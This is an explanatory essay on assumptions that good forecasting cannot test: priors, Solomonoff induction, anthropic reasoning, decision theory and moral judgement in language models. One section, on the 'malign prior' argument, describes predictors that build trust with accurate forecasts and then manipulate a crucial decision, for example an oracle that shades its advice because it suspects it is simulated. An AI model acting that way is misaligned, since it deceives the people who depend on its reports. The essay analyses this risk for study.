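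Models have improved since most of these experiments, and the leading ones now answer nearly all the simple questions in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly on a single try. Whether they will resist implanted beliefs is less clear. Sutradhar and Roger think more capable models might, because they know more and can better notice when an implanted belief conflicts with what they know. But Slocum and colleagues found that, among 2025 models, larger ones accepted the false facts at least as readily as smaller ones.

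For most facts about the world, a developer who suspects an error can find out the truth and correct the model. Developers can't do this when only the system has the relevant information, as with the theft from the vault. They then depend on the system's own report, which they can't check independently.

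## Metaphysical and philosophical assumptions that data do not test

Some questions, unlike those about birthdays or voter registration deadlines, have no answer that anyone can look up. Two forecasters could give identical probabilities for every election, storm and court case for a hundred years and still disagree about how many observers the universe contains, or about which choice is rational when everyone agrees on the facts. Their scores would be the same because the scored questions don't test the assumptions they disagree about.

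### What evidence does to prior odds

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for learning from evidence. After each observation, a reasoner multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the observation's probability under the first to its probability under the second. Suppose hypothesis A starts at 3 to 1 over hypothesis B, and rain has a probability of 0.8 under A and 0.4 under B. If it rains, the odds rise to 6 to 1. If rain had a probability of 0.8 under both, the odds would stay at 3 to 1. Hypotheses that assign the same probability to every observation therefore keep their prior odds, however many observations the reasoner makes.

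Many theories of induction assign higher prior probabilities to simpler hypotheses. They represent each hypothesis as a computer program and halve its prior for every extra bit (binary digit) of length. A program 10 bits shorter than its rival therefore starts out 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable. If the two programs always make the same predictions, no data can change that ratio.

A low prior matters less when hypotheses make different predictions. If the odds against a hypothesis start at a billion to one, it takes only about 30 observations, each twice as probable under that hypothesis as under its rival, to make the two equally probable. But no evidence can raise a prior of zero, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. A system that gave zero probability to an infinite universe could forecast elections as well as anyone, but it would reject every theory that implied an infinite universe,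 however strong the astronomical evidence.

### What Solomonoff induction guarantees

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a way of predicting, now called Solomonoff induction, that gives every computable hypothesis some weight. It treats data, such as a camera's output, as a string of zeros and ones. Every computer program that can predict such a string is a hypothesis, and a program n bits long gets a prior weight of 1/2ⁿ. The method's forecast is the average of all the programs' forecasts, weighted by their current probabilities.

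Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains why this average can never do much worse than any one program in it. The probability that the average gives to a whole stream is the sum, over all the programs, of each program's prior weight, w, times the probability that the program gives to the stream. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one term. Taking logarithms shows that the average's total log loss exceeds the program's by at most ln(1/w). For a program 1,000 bits long, that is 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693 nats. Over a billion observations, the excess averages less than a millionth of a nat per observation.

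A similar limit applies when the source of the data is partly random. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, measure the gap between the forecast and the true probabilities at each step by the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero only if the two are identical. Over an endless stream, the expected gaps add up to at most K ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the source. Because this total is finite, the expected gaps must shrink towards zero, so the forecasts converge on the true probabilities.

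This guarantee covers forecasts of the stream the predictor observes. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that a predictor can forecast well without identifying the true source. Suppose one program simulates a material world with a camera in it, and another simulates a single mind that dreams the same pictures. If both print the same bits, the data never change the odds between them. The limit also doesn't restrict when the errors happen, so all 693 nats could fall on a few forecasts that matter a great deal.

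No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor is reliable on every computable stream of bits. For any such predictor, someone could write a program that calculates its next forecast and then prints the bit with the lower forecast probability, or either bit if they tie. The predictor would lose at least ln 2 (about 0.69) nats on every bit, even though a second copy of the program would predict the whole stream perfectly. Sterkenburg concludes that every learner anyone can build has an inductive bias, which will suit some kinds of data and not others.

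The preference for short programs also depends on the programming language. A hypothesis that is 10 bits shorter than its rival in one language may be 10 bits longer in another. Sterkenburg notes that changing the language can change the probability of a given stream by any factor. A suitable choice of language and computing limits can also make any existing predictor count as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. Describing a neural network this way is therefore little help in judging whether its assumptions are sensible.

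### How many observers exist

Anthropics is the study of what people can infer from the fact that they exist and are making observations. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* discusses its best-known puzzle, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher". In it, physicists have narrowed the possibilities to two theories. The universe contains a trillion trillion observers under theory T1 and a trillion trillion trillion under T2. The physicists consider the theories equally likely and plan an experiment to decide between them. A philosopher says the experiment is unnecessary because T2 is already about a trillion times more likely.

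The philosopher is using the self-indication assumption, under which a person's own existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to their number. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* explains that this assumption shifts the odds between these two theories by a factor of a trillion. Under the main rival, the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist, which leaves the odds at 1 to 1. *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning* (2020) reports that Bostrom finds this answer more reasonable.

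The two rules give the same probabilities for everyday forecasts. The universe contains the same number of observers whether or not Tesla meets its delivery target this quarter, so the self-indication assumption multiplies the probabilities of both outcomes by the same factor and the odds don't change. A tournament made up of such questions would not distinguish between the two rules, however long it ran.

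The physicists' experiment might not settle the matter either. Suppose it gives the wrong answer one time in a million, and it favours T1. Someone who uses the self-sampling assumption then favours T1 by a million to one. Someone who uses the self-indication assumption started at a trillion to one for T2, so still favours T2 by a million to one. Both have updated correctly on the same result. Neither can build up a track record on such questions, because there is only one universe.

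The self-sampling assumption has a strange consequence of its own, known as the doomsday argument. Suppose 100 billion people have been born so far, and the total will eventually be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. A person picked at random from all of them has a 1 in 2 chance of being among the first 100 billion if the total is 200 billion, but only a 1 in 2,000 chance if it is 200 trillion. By this rule, the fact that you are living now multiplies the odds of the smaller total against the larger by a thousand. The self-indication assumption favours the larger total by the same factor, which cancels the effect.

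Olum, in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, accepts that the presumptuous philosopher is right, as long as the two theories are about equally likely before anyone considers the number of observers. If a theory starts out extremely improbable, its low prior could cancel what it gains from having more observers. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* raises a harder case, in which the same reasoning makes any theory with infinitely many observers infinitely more likely than any theory with finitely many. Philosophers who choose between the rules mostly weigh which of these consequences is harder to accept, and a forecaster's record does not help them judge that.

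### Newcomb's problem

People can agree about every probability and still disagree about what to do. In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a transparent box holding $1,000. A predictor has studied you, filled the boxes and left. It put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Its predictions are right for 99% of people who take only the closed box and 99% of people who take both.

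Evidential decision theory recommends the choice that would be the best news about your payoff. If you take only the closed box, it has a 99% chance of containing the million, so the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If you take both, the expected value is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking only the closed box, as it would for any predictor more than 50.05% accurate.

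Causal decision theory compares what each choice would cause. Your choice can't change what is already in the boxes. If m is the probability that the closed box is full, taking it alone is worth $1,000,000 × m. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever m is, so taking both is the better choice under causal decision theory.

In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist takes both boxes even though she expects, usually correctly, that the closed one will be empty. She also accepts that people who take only the closed box nearly always leave rich. An evidential decision theorist makes the same predictions but takes only the closed box, so better forecasts wouldn't change the causal theorist's mind.

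Results do not settle the dispute, because choosing how to compare them is very nearly the same as choosing between the theories. People who take one box average $990,000, which is more than people who take both. But causal decision theorists argue that the predictor had already decided to reward those people before they chose, so each of them would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

Further thought can narrow the disagreement a little. A causal decision theorist who hears about the game before the predictor studies her has a reason to commit to taking one box, since the commitment would cause the predictor to put in the million. The two theories agree in that version, but they still disagree if the predictor has already filled the boxes.

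### Why a good record cannot justify the principles behind it

Jesse Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni, two AI safety researchers, argued in 2024 that this difficulty is general. They examined several meanings of the common advice to adopt whichever principles "perform best" and found that each either permits a very wide range of beliefs or relies on an assumption that performance can't supply.

Being rational can mean never making a series of choices that is certain to leave you worse off than another available series. Theorems show that people who meet this standard act as if they had some prior and were maximising some measure of value. But the theorems don't pick out a particular prior, so followers of either anthropic rule could meet the standard.

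Another meaning is doing well in the long run. Some learning methods provably come close to the best available strategy if they can keep trying alternatives and seeing the results. Those proofs don't help with decisions that people can make only once or whose most important results nobody will observe.

Saying that a method "works" most naturally means that it has worked well so far. Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that past success is a reason to trust a method on a new problem only if whatever made it succeed before is still present. For example, gut feeling may be a good guide to people's characters but a poor one to the stock market. Deciding which old cases resemble the new one requires beliefs about how the method works, and if the only support for those beliefs is the method's record, the argument is circular. They conclude that reasoners also need principles they accept on other grounds,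 such as a preference for simpler explanations.

A track record still has some value as evidence. If we assume that the atmosphere will go on working as it does now, a thousand good storm forecasts are strong evidence about the next one. That assumption is modest, and almost everyone shares it. Inferring the right anthropic rule from the same forecasts requires a much bolder assumption.

DiGiovanni later used the term "wisdom concepts" for ideas that help define what counts as a catastrophic mistake, but on which nobody can clearly verify that one view is more correct than another. His examples include priors, anthropics, decision theory, and how to account for possibilities one has not thought of. He imagines a conversation between two copies of an AI system that excels at everything people can check. The first copy gives a probability of 0.213 for a question about distant superintelligences,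 and defends the principles behind it by citing its good Brier scores. The second objects that those principles are the standard by which they judge what "works". They consider asking more copies of themselves, and then working out what their developers would have thought after ideal reflection, but they can't say what would make reflection ideal.

DiGiovanni worries that if such questions are left to future AI systems, a bad starting assumption could persist, because the first systems people rely on will shape the views of their successors. For example, a system might commit itself to doing whatever the wisest version of its present self would want, and define wisdom in terms of its present method of setting priors. If the system later rejected that method, its earlier commitment would still bind it to the method.

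Bostrom had treated these as matters of design in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He listed decision theory and epistemology, which includes the prior and the theory of anthropics, as choices separate from the content of a system's goals. Two systems with the same goal could therefore act very differently. He hoped that a system with sound enough foundations would notice and repair its remaining faults, so that designers would not have to get every choice exactly right. That hope is reasonable for a low prior, which evidence can raise, but not for a prior of zero. It is also doubtful for a decision theory, because a system would judge any proposed repair by the theory it already has.

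### Whether philosophical skill comes with other skills

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and decision theory, thinks AI systems may become very good at checkable work, such as coding, mathematics and science, while remaining poor at philosophy. He discussed this risk in a 2026 interview with the research organisation Forethought. His main reason for concern is that people understand how science makes progress much better than how philosophy does. Solomonoff induction is at least a rough formal model of ideal science, and he knows of nothing comparable for philosophy. An AI developer can reward a model for code that runs or a proof that a computer accepts, but has no such test for an answer to a philosophical question such as Newcomb's problem.

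The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that philosophy is a science, and that it differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another. If he is right, there is less reason to expect a large gap between an AI's ability in philosophy and its ability in other sciences. But his view alone doesn't give developers a test they could train on.

Others expect sound reasoning to come with intelligence, because true beliefs help with almost any goal. For example, a system whose goal is to cure diseases has to be right about cells. This argument is strong where a false belief would lead to a visible failure, but a system that uses the wrong anthropic rule may never fail at anything because of it.

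In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous philosophy writer Bentham's Bulldog gives a better argument for optimism, based on evolution. The general reasoning ability that helped humans reproduce turned out to work on philosophical questions too. People seem to know many things they can't verify, such as that distant stars still exist after they pass out of view for good, or that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with false memories and fossils in place. AI systems might also acquire whatever lets humans know such things.

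These examples are persuasive, but they also show how much depends on the prior. The five-minute hypothesis fits every observation as well as ordinary history does, and people reject it because it seems absurdly contrived. An AI system with a similar sense of what is contrived would reject it too. But thoughtful people who have much the same sense of what is contrived disagree about the two anthropic rules. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that careful reflection might only make a system's beliefs internally consistent, in which case an error in its starting points would survive.

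Bentham's Bulldog also describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman for getting trustworthy answers. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways. One might put more weight on intuitions about particular cases, and another on simplicity. The developers would then test the systems on checkable questions in mathematics, science and forecasting, and use whichever did best to answer the philosophical questions.

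The plan would eliminate ways of reasoning that are bad in general. It would also give a reason to prefer one way of reasoning over another when the same habit affects both checkable and uncheckable questions. For instance, a system that overrates its first impressions will probably do so in both physics and ethics. But the plan can't choose between systems that tie on the checkable questions, such as two that differ only in their anthropic rule. Bentham's Bulldog raises a related doubt, that good reasoning about checkable matters may mostly mean finding simple theories that fit the data, while philosophy may also require starting from the right intuitions.

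In another proposal, human philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their arguments, and the best systems would then grade the next generation. This relies on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce. A Forethought discussion questions whether people could tell that an AI system was superhuman at philosophy, since they would have to judge work above their own level. Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting conclusions that several different methods reach, although systems that learned from the same human writing could also converge on its mistakes.

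### A predictor that suspects it is in a simulation

The most extreme case of an untested assumption affecting a forecast comes from a 2016 argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the prior used in Solomonoff induction is "malign". He argued that beings in other possible worlds could use the prior to manipulate anyone who relied on Solomonoff induction's forecasts. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in detail.

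Several different programs could predict what a certain person will type next. One simulates the person and the surrounding room. Another simulates the whole universe from its beginning and then locates the person's keyboard. A third simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants run a simulation of ours. Solomonoff induction measures simplicity by a program's length and ignores its running time, so simulating a whole universe may count as simpler than simulating one room, which has a complicated history.

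A very short program might be enough to specify a universe with intelligent life. Xu uses the Game of Life, in which a few simple rules determine which cells in a grid turn on and off, and guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would specify such a universe, its starting pattern and a place from which to read the output. He estimates that describing someone who is using the Solomonoff prior for an important decision takes at least a million bytes, so specifying another universe adds little by comparison.

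The inhabitants of that universe might realise that, because it is simple, its program has weight in the prior. If they want to influence other worlds, they can control the place the program's output comes from and print predictions there. They would print accurate predictions for years to maintain their program's weight. Then, just before a decision they care about, they would print whatever would lead the decision-maker to do what they want.

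Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then switches need not be longer than one that simply predicts well, because nobody has to write the switch into the program. The switch follows from the plans of the inhabitants, who themselves follow from the simple laws of their universe. Xu also argues that manipulators with opposing aims might not cancel out, because one simple universe might have most of the influence over a given decision, or a hundred rivals might agree that each will act with a probability of 1%.

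The convergence theorem doesn't rule out such an attack. Suppose the manipulators' programs have 90% of the weight at the crucial moment, and all of them are nearly certain of something false. The predictor then gives the truth a probability of only about 0.1, which adds 2.3 nats to its loss. The theorem's bound on total loss is 693 nats even if the true source is only 1,000 bits long. The next observation shows that the forecast was false, but by then somebody may have acted on it. If the forecast was about an option that the person then rejected, nobody observes the outcome, and the manipulators' programs keep their weight.

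The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different objection. The inhabitants of a computable universe could influence the Solomonoff prior, but they can't calculate it, so they can't simulate the people using it or predict how those people would use it. They could simulate people who use a practical substitute. But a practical predictor has to return answers in a reasonable time, so it would give little weight to programs that run whole universes before producing any output, and the inhabitants couldn't influence it. One reply was that manipulation doesn't require a full simulation, just as an expert on a panel of ten can often guess what will impress the government without simulating it. This answers the point about prediction, but it doesn't show that a practical predictor would give such slow programs any weight.

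Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that the danger does not depend on the Solomonoff prior. He imagines an honest, superintelligent oracle that advises humanity on whether to fight an alien civilisation or accept its demands. It must predict whether the President will approve of each choice ten years later. By any normal calculation, war would turn out better. But the oracle also considers whether it is more likely to be in a simulation than in the original world. If it is in a simulation, what happens next may depend on what the simulation's makers want. On this version, the danger comes from a predictor taking seriously the argument that it may be in a simulation, which any predictor able to follow the argument might do.

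Wyeth had long been sceptical of Christiano's malign prior argument. He thought that if a good predictor assigns substantial probability to the simulation, people should too, so nobody is being tricked. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) explains what partly persuaded him. Solomonoff induction's prior doesn't assume that the predictor runs on a computer inside the world it predicts, so the data might come from anywhere, even the inside of a star. A program for the ordinary world therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data reach a decision-maker on an inhabited planet. A program for simulators who care only about decision-makers can omit most of those bits, so it may have an advantage that people would not give it, because they know that predictors exist inside the world.

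Wyeth also lists what the argument requires. The simulators' universe must be simple and must produce intelligent life fairly early. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes, have enormous computing power, and perhaps coordinate with rivals. Our universe must be computable too. Every important moment that passes without interference counts against the hypothesis, although Wei Dai replies that the simulators could keep starting new simulations that match our history so far. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". That seems right given how many conditions must hold, though nobody has a good way to estimate the probability.

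For this problem to arise in a real AI system, further conditions would have to hold. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* points out that a predictor that gets every answer right, in use as well as in training, has no room to manipulate anyone. The problem can arise only if a system's inductive bias favours hypotheses that match the training data but fail later. Today's language models also do limited computation per token, so they can't simulate a universe for billions of years to see what its inhabitants print.

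Matolcsi's version requires much less. A system would have to reason explicitly about its own situation, assign a substantial probability to being in a simulation whose makers interfere, and let this change a forecast that people then act on. Language models have the simulation argument in their training data and can repeat it, but that doesn't mean it affects their forecasts.

*Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* suggests judging predictors by how well they would do on the assumption that they are not in a simulation. A commenter objected that a system seems defective if it assumes this without evidence either way. The author replied that the assumption would do little harm in practice, because the system could help people reach a time when they could safely work through the philosophical questions.

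## Whether a good predictor acquires correct moral judgement

Ordinary text rarely discusses anthropic rules, but it is full of moral opinions, so a language model can learn from it what people think is right and wrong. Training the model to predict text rewards it for matching those opinions, including the mistaken ones.

### From "is" to "ought"

The Scottish philosopher David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be, without explaining how the second follow from the first. On the usual reading, he meant that no set of purely factual premises implies a moral conclusion. "Fish feel pain when they suffocate" does not imply that suffocating them is wrong unless we add a moral premise, such as "causing needless pain is wrong". Observations can test the claim about pain, but they can't test the moral premise in the same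 way because it makes no predictions.

A predictor's score depends only on what people say and do. Suppose 60% of the writers who discuss spanking call it wrong and 40% defend it. A model that gives "wrong" a probability of 0.6 has an expected log loss of 0.67 nats per case, while one that gives it 0.99 has an expected loss of 1.85. These losses are the same whether or not spanking is wrong.

To predict moral writing well, a model has to learn who holds which view and how each side argues. The studies that *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews suggest that models learn this. Researchers can read moral concepts from the activations of models that had no training on moral labels. But models also adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. This helps them predict text, since a conservative's letter continues differently from a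 liberal's, but it leaves open which view, if any, is the model's own.

### A moral consensus from before 1930

Once-common moral views that most people now reject make a useful test. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) used Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter language model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930. They turned 12 questions from old opinion polls into sentence openings and had Talkie and a modern model, GPT-5.5, complete each one with a verdict and a reason.

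The two models gave opposite answers on 10 of the 12. Talkie's output described interracial marriage as "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage" and spanking a misbehaving child as "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse".

Yakura and colleagues chose contested questions, so GPT-5.5 and Talkie probably agree more often on moral questions in general than they did on these. GPT-5.5 is also far more capable and was fine-tuned, while the version of Talkie that completed the sentences was only pre-trained. A fairer comparison would use the modern counterpart that Talkie's developers provide, which has the same design and amount of training computation, according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*. Talkie is also not a reliable guide to what people thought in 1930. Its verdicts matched majority opinion on only five of the eight questions from Gallup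 polls, the earliest of which dates from 1936, and its training text over-represents people who could get published.

Other historical models show the same pattern. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish text written before 1918. When the developers prompted one with a period phrase about "the Jewish question", it produced the stock antisemitic figure of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The developers count this as evidence that the model learned its training distribution faithfully. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports that a classical Chinese model reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy.

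A model that predicted pre-1930 text more accurately might not have had better moral judgement. That text includes John Stuart Mill's 1869 case for the equality of women and the work of many other dissenters. A more capable model would have predicted both Mill's arguments and his opponents' more accurately, but agreeing with Mill would not have improved its score.

Better prediction can correct a moral view that rests on a factual mistake. Talkie's argument against interracial marriage is a claim about how such marriages turn out, and its argument for spanking is a claim about how children behave afterwards. Researchers can test both claims. A model with good data on marriages would not make the first claim, and someone who opposed interracial marriage only for that reason ought to change their mind. But Talkie's argument for the death penalty was that murder is too dreadful to punish too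 severely, and no data on crime would refute that.

A predictor can also learn how moral opinion changes. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2020) traced shifts in attitudes to slavery and democracy over centuries from text alone. A model might extend such trends and correctly forecast what people will think in 2100, but that would not be enough reason to think those people will be right.

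### Three explanations for eating cake

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone isn't enough to infer what people want. This is a problem for the proposal that a system could set aside what people say about morality, work out what they want from their behaviour, and count an outcome as good if it gives them what they want.

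They split a person into two parts. A reward function, R, scores every action in every situation by how much the person wants it. A planner, p, turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The person's policy, π, is the list of what they do in every situation, so p(R) = π. An observer can see π but not R or p.

Suppose a woman eats cake whenever somebody offers it. At least three explanations fit:

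| Explanation | Value to her of eating | Value to her of refusing | How she chooses | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants cake and is competent | 1 | 0 | takes the option she values most | eats |
| She dislikes cake and always errs | −1 | 0 | takes the option she values least | eats |
| She eats from habit and wants nothing | 0 | 0 | eats, whatever the values | eats |

Infinitely many other pairs of planner and reward function fit her behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π. They also assume that the observer already knows π perfectly. Such an observer would predict everything the woman does, including what she says about cake, so it would learn nothing by watching her for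 longer.

In physics, choosing between theories that make all the same predictions has no practical consequences. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of two theories of gravity that always agree. But the choice between explanations of the woman's behaviour matters to anyone who wants to help her. If she wants the cake, a helper should buy her more, and if she dislikes it and keeps making a mistake, the helper should hide it.

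Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward function together. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. All three explanations in the table come close to that minimum, because each needs only the policy and a short rule, such as "give 1 to whatever she does, give 0 to everything else, and pick the highest".

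A realistic explanation would probably be longer, for example that she loves cake, wants to lose weight, and has little self-control in the evening. It would have to describe her desires and mistakes separately and specify how large each mistake is. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include hundreds of such details.

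Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part as a conjecture, supported by informal arguments. Their result about reversed preferences doesn't depend on it. If we reverse the sign of every value in the true explanation and have the planner reverse the signs back before it chooses, the behaviour is the same and the program is only slightly longer. They argue that any reasonable programming language can express a reversal briefly. If the two reversals add five bits to the program, Solomonoff's prior gives the reversed explanation 1/32 of the probability of the true one, and no amount of observed behaviour changes that ratio.

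### Assumptions, teaching and what language models already know

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of Hume's problem, and their remedy is to add "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Nobody can derive these assumptions from observations alone. People must already share some of them, since they constantly judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and they often agree.

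A common assumption is that people usually choose what they want but make random mistakes. In the standard version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to its value. If a woman values eating cake at 1 and refusing it at 0, she will eat it e/(e + 1), or 73%, of the time. An observer who makes this assumption and sees her eat cake 73% of the time can infer that she values eating it 1 more than refusing it, and can reject the explanation that she dislikes cake. The assumption fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. For example, the observer would conclude that someone who misses every deadline wants to miss them.

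Developers can also teach a model moral judgements directly, through fine-tuning. This supplies moral premises that prediction alone does not, but it also passes on the teachers' errors. For example, developers in 1930 might well have rated Talkie's answer on interracial marriage highly.

A third reply is that language models have already picked up the assumptions they need. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett started a long debate in 2023 with *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He was addressing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had warned for years that human values are difficult to specify to a machine. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had illustrated the problem with a genie that is asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building and hurls her out. Barnett argued that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average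 person, and could say openly which were which. He concluded that specifying human values was easier than the institute had suggested. His claim was about GPT-4's moral judgement, not about whether it cared about those values.

Barnett's argument is compatible with the theorem. People often write about what they and others want and where they go wrong, as in "she ate the cake and regretted it". A model that predicts such sentences has to learn how people tell desires from mistakes. Anyone who relies on what the model has learned is still making the modest normative assumption that people's accounts of their own wants are a fair guide to those wants.

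Critics replied that "human values" can mean either what people say they value when asked, or what they would value after learning and reflecting far more than anyone has. Answering everyday moral questions well is evidence that a model knows what people say they value. Talkie is an example of how far those stated values can be from anything we would now accept.

### How models' moral judgements compare with people's

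Models often give the same moral verdicts as people. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests based on the Moral Machine, a very large online study of whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Larger models' preferences are close to people's overall preferences, such as sparing humans over animals, but much more extreme. Where people are divided, a model may choose the majority's option nearly every time, rather than choosing each option about as often as people do.

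People and models can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. Machidon and Centa Strahovnik (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected verdicts and reasons from both on 500 moral questions. The models often agreed with the majority verdict, but they gave systematically different weight than people did to considerations such as harm, respect, promises and whether an excuse was relevant. One judge may condemn a broken promise because it hurt somebody, and another because they think breaking a promise is wrong in itself. They will disagree about a broken promise that hurts nobody. Agreement on familiar cases is therefore limited evidence of agreement on unfamiliar ones.

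MoReBench, which Chiu and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests reasoning as well as verdicts. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas. Each public dilemma comes with a list of 10 to 30 points that a good analysis should cover. Philosophers wrote the lists, and an automated judge checks which points a model's answer covers. Leading models scored only about 60 to 75%.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that this result reflects the test more than the models. For 100 of the dilemmas, they asked models to write the list of points, as the philosophers had done.

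| Model | Share of the philosophers' points in the model's own list | Score for its ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

They also found that 44% of the philosophers' 11,450 points broke the benchmark's rule that a point should be general enough for most good answers to include it. After they had AI models rewrite those points, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

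Zhu and Lazar make a good case that the original scores understated the models' ability, but their own figures may overstate it. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a tiny model, listed nearly as many of the philosophers' points as models that are far more capable in other ways, so listing considerations may simply be easy. Deciding which considerations matter most in a given case is harder, and Zhu and Lazar accept that this kind of test can't fully assess whether a model's recommendation follows from its reasoning. Having AI models reword the test also risks making it easier for AI models in particular. Nobody has scored human philosophers' ordinary answers against the lists, so we can't say whether a score of 70% is better or worse than an expert's.

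Zhu and Lazar cite Dillion and colleagues (2025), who found that a language model rivalled a professional ethicist in perceived moral expertise. The study measured how convincing the model was, which could differ from how often it was right.

Models do less well when irrelevant details change. Zhu and Lazar also cite Shaw and colleagues (2026), who found that incidental emotional context could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in clear-cut cases. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports similar tests on seven models. Positive emotions made the models more accepting of actions, and negative emotions made them less accepting. These shifts reversed up to 20% of the models' yes-or-no verdicts, while human participants showed no such systematic shift. More capable models shifted less, so general progress may reduce this fault.

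Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that some biases that come from people are stronger in models' moral decisions. One is favouring inaction, as when someone would rather let a large harm happen than cause a smaller one. It is hard to say how far this is an error, because some moral theories hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Changing a verdict because of irrelevant wording, however, is a fault under almost any moral theory.

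Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) distinguish moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them for the right reasons. They argue that current tests mostly measure performance. Zhu and Lazar agree that their own results don't settle whether models judge for the right reasons.

### Whether a better reasoner would discover moral truths

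All these tests compare models with people, but a moral realist can hope that models will surpass human moral judgement. Mathematicians learn by reasoning, not observation, that there are infinitely many primes, and AI systems can now prove theorems that no human mathematician had been able to prove. If moral truths can also be discovered by reasoning, a system that reasons better than people should discover more of them, including some that contradict its training text.

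Past moral progress gives some support to the idea that a good predictor would acquire correct moral judgement. Critics of slavery often pointed out that its defenders had no good reason to exclude enslaved people from principles the defenders already accepted. A capable reasoner could find many more such inconsistencies. But an inconsistency shows only that at least one of two beliefs is wrong. Someone who thinks that pain is bad and that a fish's pain doesn't matter could become consistent by caring about fish or by deciding that only human pain is bad. Consistency doesn't determine which of these to choose, but the owner of a fish farm has to act on one of them.

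The hope also depends on the starting points being roughly right, and evolutionary debunking arguments challenge that. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain these arguments with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true (one species of baobab does grow wild there), but you no longer have a good reason to hold it, because the pill would have made you believe it whether or not it was true.

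Debunkers say that natural selection shaped our moral beliefs by favouring people who cared for their children and cooperated with their neighbours. Those people left more descendants whether or not caring and cooperating are morally right. Sharon Street argues that it would therefore be an extraordinary coincidence if our values matched moral truths that are independent of us. The argument extends easily to language models, because their moral views come from human writing. If the writers' views don't track moral truth, there is no obvious reason why a model's should.

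Evolution gives less reason to doubt mathematical beliefs than moral ones. Selection plausibly favoured true beliefs about small numbers, because someone who saw three lions go into a cave and two come out was safer believing that one was still inside. It is much harder to explain how the truth of a moral belief would have helped anyone survive, beyond the help that came from holding the belief.

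Debunking arguments are very controversial, and some philosophers object that they would undermine too many of our other beliefs as well. Dale and Saad think arguments against all values are the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject such an argument than to give up most of what one believes. Other debunking arguments are narrower. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undercuts egoism but not impartial benevolence, and François Jaquet makes a debunking argument against the tendency to favour our own species. A system that accepted one of these narrower arguments could correct some human values by relying on others. If an argument against all values succeeds, the system can't do this, because any standard it might use for the correction is itself a value that the argument undermines.

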